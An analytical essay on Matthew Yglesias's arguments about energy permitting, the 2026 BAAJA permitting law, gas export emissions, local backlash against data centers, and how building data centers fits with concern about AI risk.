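By August 2026 Yglesias was describing a broader trade in which environmentalists would get faster approval of long-distance transmission and large wind and solar farms, and the other side would get gas pipelines and perhaps liquefied gas export terminals. He sees no economic or national security conflict between these projects, only a conflict among interest groups in Congress.

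Bordoff compared this to the deal that ended the ban on exporting crude oil in return for longer tax credits for renewables, which Yglesias called "a tremendous win". Congress passed that deal in December 2015, not in 2013 or 2014 as the two men guessed. It is a slightly awkward precedent for environmentalists, because it allowed oil exports indefinitely but extended the tax credits for only a few years.

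Yglesias thinks the climate cost of the fossil half is small, because blocking American gas does little to reduce the world's use of it. When the United States holds gas back, the price rises and other countries produce more. If producers and buyers react equally strongly to the price, holding back 100 units cuts world consumption by 50. If producers react three times as strongly as buyers, it falls by only 25. Some buyers will also switch to coal, as Europeans did when Russia cut off their gas, and that offsets part or all of the benefit. Yglesias says he can't tell whether American gas exports raise or lower world emissions. That uncertainty is reasonable, but he gives no estimate to support his claim that restricting exports is a "very, very weak" tool.

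The strongest technical challenge comes from Representative Sean Casten's thread *This Yglesias piece in the NYT is horrifically bad*. Casten points out that methane, the main component of natural gas, warms the planet over 80 times as much as carbon dioxide in its first 20 years, so he argues that even a small leak makes gas worse than coal. Exporting gas is even worse, because delivering 100 units in liquid form takes nearly 120 units of gas.

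A rough calculation supports part of this. An efficient gas turbine releases about 0.33 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and a coal plant releases about 1 ton. If methane is 80 times as potent as carbon dioxide, leaks would have to reach about 7 percent of the gas burned before gas caused more warming than coal over 20 years. Liquefying the gas lowers that threshold to about 5 percent, not counting shipping. For a turbine that is only 35 percent efficient, the threshold is about 3 percent even without liquefaction. Most national estimates of American leakage range from 1 to 3 percent, so gas usually causes less warming than coal in an efficient turbine, but the margin is thin in the inefficient ones that some data centers use. If the gas replaces wind or nuclear power instead of coal, it adds to warming at any leakage rate. The Revolving Door Project's *Yglesias' Third Bad Permitting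 Argument* (2025) argues more broadly that expanding fossil fuels threatens whatever progress clean energy brings.

The export terminals are also a problem by Yglesias's own reasoning. He wrote in 2022 that limited export capacity was keeping American gas prices from rising too much, and that more exports would bring American and European prices closer together. Data centers have since made the country's electricity more dependent on gas. Terminals that send gas to Europe would tend to raise bills nearly everywhere, even though pipelines to New England could lower bills there.

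### How a power line gets approved

SunZia, a transmission line that carries wind power from New Mexico toward Arizona and California, took nearly two decades to get through permitting and lawsuits. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which is meant to speed up such projects. It changes nearly every stage that such a line has to pass.

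The developer has to get the line into regional plans and settle who pays for it. This is hard because utilities have little reason to plan a line that mostly helps another utility's customers, and each wants its neighbors to pay. In 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, ordered utilities and grid operators to plan further ahead. BAAJA goes further than that order, according to *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026).

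Each state along the route must also approve the line, and a single state can stall it by never answering. In 2005, Congress gave FERC the power to approve lines that states had not, but court decisions in favor of states, landowners and environmental groups made that power hard to use. Under BAAJA, developers can go to FERC if a state has neither approved nor rejected the line after a year.

A line that crosses federal land usually needs a NEPA review as well. The new law limits the scope and length of these reviews and exempts projects that string new cables along existing routes. That exemption may make a difference sooner than the law's other changes. St. John cites a 2024 report by the University of California, Berkeley, and the think tank GridLab, which found that widespread use of advanced cables on existing routes could make transmission capacity grow four times as fast by 2035.

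Opponents can then sue. BAAJA cuts the time they have to do so from several years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). Lenders would therefore find out sooner whether a project faces a lawsuit, though the shorter deadline doesn't speed up a lawsuit once it is filed.

The wind farm at the end of the line must also wait to connect to the grid while engineers study whether the grid can handle its power and what upgrades that would require. BAAJA requires grid planners to consolidate some of this work, according to *Democrats, Split the Deal* (2026), an anonymous page that opposes the law but praises its grid provisions.

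Yglesias seldom goes into this kind of legal detail. He is most specific about solar farms. In an undated Slow Boring post, he criticizes a report from the Roosevelt Institute and the Climate & Community Institute that claimed to show how to build solar faster. The report proposes putting some forests and deserts off limits and giving communities money to negotiate with developers. Yglesias answers that building faster means reducing local people's power to derail projects. This is in tension with his view that counties should bargain hard over data centers, because a county that can't refuse a project has much less to bargain with.

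Bordoff raised a concern by citing Robert Moses, the New York official who drove highways through city neighborhoods until local opposition stopped him. Yglesias accepts that some bad projects would get built. He thinks Americans since 1970 have worried too much about bad highways and too little about useful projects that never get built, and he notes that the New Deal's dams also flooded land and had opponents. His history is fair, but people who lose their homes to a project rarely gain the most from it, and he says little about compensating them.

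### The deal Congress made

BAAJA is close to the trade Yglesias described in August, before the senators announced their agreement on September 30. An earlier attempt had shown how easily such a deal can lose support. In December 2025 the House voted 221–196 for the SPEED Act, a bill to shorten environmental reviews, as Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025) reported. To win over some Republicans, a sponsor had given the president more discretion to scrap recently permitted projects. The main clean power lobby withdrew its support, according to Reason (2025), and leading Senate Democrats said the bill did not do enough for transmission and clean energy. The SPEED Act has not become law.

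Two Republican and two Democratic senators wrote BAAJA instead. The Senate passed it 62–33, according to Bennet (2026) in *What does permitting reform have to do with housing?*, a Slow Boring explainer. The House passed it 249–176, with 46 Democrats in favor and 165 against, according to Plumer and Diaz (2026) in *Congress Passes Sweeping Bill to Speed Up Pipelines, Power Lines and Mines*. The law also limits reviews under the Clean Water Act, protects permits already issued, and includes provisions to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, as Geman (2026) wrote in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*. Critics told Axios, Geman's outlet, that it weakens environmental protections and reduces the role of Native American tribes in historic preservation reviews.

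The two sides disagree less about transmission than the vote suggests. St. John reports that three research groups found the transmission changes would lower costs and emissions. *Democrats, Split the Deal* cites an estimate from one of them, the Rhodium Group, that the law could cut power plant emissions by as much as 18 percent by 2040, but objects that the estimate leaves out emissions from extra drilling and pipelines. The Natural Resources Defense Council opposed the law, yet its own modeling found "real but modest" climate benefits from the transmission provisions. Household savings also look modest. Dillen (2026), in *Ezra Klein Is Wrong About the Permitting Bill*, cites Rhodium's estimate of $50 to $78 a year off electricity bills in 2040. Dillen, who leads the environmental law group Earthjustice, supports the transmission provisions but thinks the rest of the law gives up too much.

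Much now depends on an administration that Yglesias accuses of sabotaging renewables. Protecting existing permits doesn't help a wind farm that is still waiting for one. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, warned of "a very high price" if the administration continues its "political vendetta" against solar and wind (DiGangi 2026, *Permitting bill heads to Trump's desk as Democrats eye additional reforms*). The day before Trump signed the law, the Environmental Protection Agency released a rule to curtail states' oversight of pipelines and mines (Portuondo 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*). The administration is willing to carry out the parts of the bargain that help fossil fuels, but the parts that help clean energy may have to wait for a different administration.

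### What holds data centers up now

For data centers due to open before about 2030, equipment and grid connections are a bigger constraint than permitting. Few transmission lines started under BAAJA will carry power this decade, because lines take far longer to build than data centers and agencies still have to write the rules that put the new law into effect. New cables on existing routes are the most likely exception.

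Gas won't fill the gap quickly either. New turbines are so scarce that faster pipeline permits mainly help companies that already have turbines on order. Solar farms and batteries don't need turbines, so quicker approvals could help them sooner. Even apart from climate, this is a reason to think Trump's obstruction of renewables hurts the AI industry he wants to promote.

These limits are connected, though. Grid connections are slow partly because the country has built too few lines, and some companies buy their own turbines because they can't get a connection. Permitting reform could therefore eventually ease the equipment shortage, even though it wouldn't directly increase the supply of turbines or transformers.

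It also has little effect on the data centers themselves. NEPA applies to federal decisions, and a data center on private land often doesn't need federal approval. The town or county usually decides, and local opponents have had real success there.

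## How does he reconcile building data centers with taking AI risk seriously?

Most local opponents of data centers talk about water, noise or electricity bills, but some people want to stop the projects because AI could put millions out of work or even cause human extinction. Yglesias takes both dangers seriously, yet he wants the country to build the power supply that AI companies are asking for. He mostly treats the two subjects separately. AI safety never came up in his hour-long Columbia Energy Exchange interview, and he says little about electricity when he writes about AI.

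### What he believes about AI

In *What the AI debate is really about* (August 2024), Yglesias complained that commentators sort everyone into "doomers" and optimists. He wrote that most people with safety concerns don't say humanity is doomed, only that a powerful technology could be disastrous if companies develop it heedlessly. An unregulated electricity industry would also kill an unacceptable number of people, he argued, but nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". He thought most of the so-called optimists were skeptics who doubt that superintelligence is coming and argue about AI much as they would about crypto or social media.

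In Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* (May 2025), Yglesias wrote that AI progress might stall, lead to a "short-term singularity or global doom scenario", or bring a normal economic transformation with large benefits and costs. He gave no probabilities and spent most of the post on the third case. For instance, payroll taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, so both could run short of money, even in a richer country, if AI shrinks the share of income that goes to wages. He said he shared some of the technology industry's optimism, provided that politicians deal with problems like this one, just as governments made house fires a minor issue by setting up fire departments and writing building codes.

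He has since become more definite about jobs. In Slow Boring's *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block* (February 2026), he wrote that AI would probably sharply reduce demand for major kinds of white-collar work, and that almost every policy question beyond the very short term now depended on how far AI would go. By July, in The Argument's episode *Why AI might not replace us after all*, he was predicting a white-collar wipeout, while Demsas and the journalist Timothy B. Lee thought people had enough time to adapt.

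The economist Brad DeLong was unconvinced. In *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, DeLong (2026) wrote that AI will have more impact than Bitcoin, but he saw no evidence that it was rapidly overturning human society. That judgment is about early 2026, and Yglesias complained that most arguments about AI focus on what it can do now, when the important question is where it is heading.

His clearest statement of the case for worrying about extinction, in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (September 2026), describes what "safetyists" believe. They think AI will become transformative and that this has a nontrivial chance of leading to human extinction. Optimists share the first belief, which is why his safety-minded acquaintances had given him mostly bullish investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares. He says this advice paid off well. He finds it a little embarrassing for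 the safety camp that its view is so hard to tell apart from optimism. He mentions 5 percent and 85 percent as estimates someone might have of the chance of extinction, but doesn't give his own in the free part of the post.

The belief that AI will be transformative helps explain how Yglesias can want data centers and also worry about AI. AI that powerful could justify using a great deal of electricity and could also do a great deal of harm. Someone who thinks AI is a bubble has much less reason to expect either. But how fast to build also depends on how likely a disaster is and whether building more slowly would make it less likely.

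### Could the economy survive a slowdown?

In the same post, a reader asked whether an international agreement to slow AI down would burst the bubble and crash the economy, so that politicians would feel forced to keep racing. Yglesias explicitly set aside the question of AI governance and addressed only the economics, so his answer does not endorse a slowdown.

Data center construction accounts for a large share of recent growth, and people often subtract it to work out what growth would be without it. Yglesias calls this partial equilibrium thinking, because it changes one thing and assumes the rest of the economy stays the same. Without data centers, many of the workers and much of the money would go elsewhere. Suppose the economy is growing by 2.0 percent a year and data centers contribute 0.8 points of that. Subtraction leaves 1.2 percent, but if 60 percent of the resources moved to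 equally productive uses, growth would be about 1.7 percent.

He had reasoned the same way on Columbia Energy Exchange about President Biden's climate spending. When unemployment is low, a new construction program has to take workers from other jobs. By the same logic, a data center slowdown would free electricians to wire apartment buildings or work on the grid. Interest rates would probably be lower too, which would help homebuilders and other borrowers.

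The economist Noah Smith is much more worried. In Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (August 2026), he argued that widespread bans would cut off the main source of American growth, cost many people their jobs and damage their retirement savings. The most obvious way this could happen is through the stock market. Eight large companies with a stake in AI made up more than a third of the value of the S&P 500 at the end of October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026). If their shares fall, shareholders feel poorer and may spend less, and companies that lose sales may cut jobs.

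The S&P 500 fell 4.36 percent on November 5, two days after the midterm elections. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, attributes the loss of about $3 trillion to fears that new Democratic governors would pause data centers. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, dispute that explanation. They note that AI stocks were already falling in October, when the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

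A common estimate is that people cut their spending by 3 cents for every dollar of stock wealth they lose. At that rate, a $3 trillion loss would reduce spending by $90 billion, or about 0.3 percent of the economy. In the example above, that would lower growth from 1.7 percent to 1.4 percent. A loss five times as large would lower it to about 0.2 percent.

Debt could make a crash worse. If data center developers can't repay their loans, lenders may cut back on credit to the businesses that are supposed to hire the displaced workers. Moving resources also takes time. An electrician can change jobs within weeks, but a factory that makes cooling equipment for servers can't easily make something else. Bank of America's economists called a sustained AI correction a major risk to the global economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'A major risk to the global economy'*).

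Yglesias is therefore right that simple subtraction exaggerates the damage, but his argument applies much better to a gradual slowdown than to a sudden ban. It also weakens a common argument for data centers, because if most of the workers would have been busy anyway, construction jobs are not much of a reason to build. The case then has to rest on what the AI is worth. He thinks the Trump administration made this mistake about growth and therefore championed the industry when it could have reassured people about electricity prices.

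### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would stop AI data center construction nationwide. The moratorium would last until national safeguards ensured that AI is safe, that workers share in the gains, and that AI doesn't raise utility prices or harm communities and the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the moratorium as a way to slow AI itself and "give democracy a chance to catch up".

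Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. It would also stop companies from expanding existing data centers, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Portuondo and Davidson (2026) reported in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill* that the bill had little chance in the current Congress.

Sanders's announcement cites the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as people who would support slowing down. Both said they would want other countries to slow down too. The export ban would partly address this by pressuring countries that depend on American chips, but it would do little to stop a country that can make its own.

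Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think the bill is a mistake. Existing data centers would keep running, and researchers would try to get more out of them, so even a year's freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only months. Companies could also save up money and power supplies, then rush to build when the ban ended. Because a data center takes up to two years to build, a ban that spared half-finished sites would at first have little effect on the supply of computing power.

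These critics also worry that the safety movement may find it harder to pass laws about AI models if it becomes associated with the exaggerated claims about water that lead many voters to oppose data centers. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, disagrees about the politics. It doesn't endorse a moratorium as good policy but argues for accepting parts of one to gain allies. For example, a county that is banning data centers might agree to add a clause against untested AI models.

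The bill has no end date and would stop construction until Congress acted, so the objection that a pause would be too short is weaker than it looks. The critics are in effect predicting that industry lobbying would get the bill repealed before then, which is plausible.

Yglesias does not appear to have commented publicly on the bill. The closest he has come is his August 2026 warning on Columbia Energy Exchange that progressives could fall into "a little bit of a trap" by blocking data centers to keep electricity cheap. In May 2025 he also wrote that effectively banning data centers to hit arbitrary climate targets wouldn't work. These arguments are about prices and climate, which are only part of what the bill is about, and they don't address the view that a worse grid would be worth accepting for a lower risk of catastrophe.

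### Is the backlash about AI?

In February 2026, Yglesias doubted the widespread prediction of a massive political backlash against AI. Several AI executives had told him privately that they expected anti-AI populism to be a major issue in the 2028 election. He subtitled *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real* "Data center skeptics are worried ..."

Whether he is right matters a lot because he wants to win support for data centers by making companies pay. A company can offer a town lower bills or more tax revenue, but it has much less to offer people who think nobody should build its product.

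Polls partly support him. Gallup found in May that 71 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their area, more than have ever opposed a local nuclear plant in its polling. The reasons people gave included water use (18 percent), energy use (18 percent) and higher utility bills (15 percent), according to figures Noahpinion quotes. But the same post quotes polls that suggest a broader dislike. In a YouGov survey for The Economist, 48 percent of voters said data centers were bad for the country and 23 percent said they were good. In a Marquette Law School survey, voters said by 65 to 35 percent that AI was bad for society. Neither result proves that people oppose data centers because they dislike AI, but many clearly object to more than a building near their home.

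Some politicians link data centers to their concerns about AI. In June, Seattle's city council voted unanimously to pause applications for large data centers for one year. One member called the pause "Seattle's position on AI and data centers" and said she would stop AI development entirely if she could, according to *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), a Seattle Times opinion essay against the pause. New York imposed a moratorium in July, and Texas followed in August. The Texas moratorium fits Yglesias's view better because the governor's order included an audit to separate serious projects from speculative ones.

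In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and sided against the industry in 40. Aronoff (2026) suggested in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* that data centers may also have helped Democrats win a surprise victory in a New Jersey congressional district. These results show how strong the opposition is but not what caused it, since a voter worried about her well and one worried about superintelligence would vote the same way.

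The technology writer Brian Merchant objects to pundits who treat opposition to data centers as a set of not-in-my-backyard complaints. In *Data centers, AI, and the 2026 elections* (2026), he argues that the backlash makes more sense alongside everything else Americans are angry about. The AI policy writer Dean Ball had predicted in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that people would increasingly express opposition to AI by fighting data centers. Ball's account seems to explain the evidence best, since a county can refuse a building permit but can't control what OpenAI trains. Yglesias was probably right about the most common complaints, but his doubts about a wider backlash have held up less well.

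### Nobody knows how many are being built

Yglesias wanted to find out whether the wave of new restrictions simply reflected a wave of new projects. In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers* (September 2026), he admitted that he had abandoned a planned article because he couldn't find out how many data centers companies had built in 2025 compared with earlier years. None of the dozens of articles he had read about the backlash gave a clear answer.

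Part of the problem is deciding what to count. The Pew Research Center counts data centers, while the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, counts the gigawatts they can draw and uses a looser definition of "planned". In Loudoun County, Virginia, one company has two separately numbered data centers with a Greek restaurant and a concrete-coating business between them. Amazon's huge site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, counts as one data center although some of its buildings are further apart than those two. Companies also keep some information secret from competitors. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* likewise says that estimates of data centers' local effects vary widely because company data is missing.

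It is hard to say how much construction the opposition has prevented, because companies might never have built some of the projects that local opponents blocked or delayed. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41 percent of planned capacity is in states that back a pause, but companies might not build all of that capacity even without a pause.

### Would faster permitting make AI more dangerous?

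AI companies use computing power to train bigger models and test new ideas, so more data centers could bring dangerous AI sooner. If safety researchers and governments need time to catch up, faster construction gives them less of it. MacCarthy and Klaus make a related argument, although they are not especially worried about catastrophe. They think slower construction would make training more expensive and weaken the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies would concentrate on useful applications of the models they have.

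Yglesias doesn't address this argument in his public writing on energy. But the permitting changes he favors may matter less here than they seem to, because most new transmission lines won't carry power until the 2030s. Someone who expects transformative AI in the next few years should care more about who gets gas turbines and grid connections now.

The main counterargument is that governments should regulate AI models directly. The same building can store hospital records or train a dangerous model, and an official who approves its power line can't tell which it will do. A law requiring companies to test powerful models before release would apply wherever the computers are. Noah Smith points out that state bans are a particularly poor way to slow AI down because data centers in Texas serve users just as well as those in New York.

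But rules about models need enforcement, and a large data center is much easier to find than a piece of software. An international agreement to limit AI would probably rely on inspectors who monitor data centers. Governments that want this option need to know where the big sites are, which is another reason to collect the data that Yglesias complains is missing.

Smith also sees a danger in AI's energy use. He thinks people could keep their jobs even if AI became better at everything, because computing power would be limited and companies would save it for the most valuable work. But people and AI both need energy, and if AI became valuable enough, its owners could bid up energy prices until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or even food. Horses lost out in a similar way when cars arrived, because people had more profitable uses for the land and labor that horses required. Smith would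 protect people by sharing the income from AI or reserving resources for them, and he thinks limiting the resources that go to AI would be good in the long run.

This is an extreme version of Yglesias's own warning that AI companies could outbid everyone else for electricity. He proposes producing more electricity, which helps as long as supply grows faster than AI's demand. If AI could profitably use almost any amount of power, producing more would not be enough, and people would need some of the protection that Smith proposes.

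Yglesias comes closest to reconciling his two positions in his 2024 post, where he compares AI with electricity. Governments made power plants much safer without giving up electricity, and they could try to do the same with AI. This is a good reason to think construction and regulation are compatible in principle. However, regulators had decades to learn from smog and accidents, while no one would be left to learn from an extinction. Even if the chance of extinction were 5 percent, the lower of the two figures he mentions, the safeguards would have to work before the danger became obvious.

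His proposed bargain with the companies could help here if governments demanded safety tests or inspections, as well as money for the grid and cleaner power, in exchange for a quick grid connection. That goes beyond anything Yglesias has proposed, and it wouldn't work on a company that runs its own gas turbines and doesn't need the connection.
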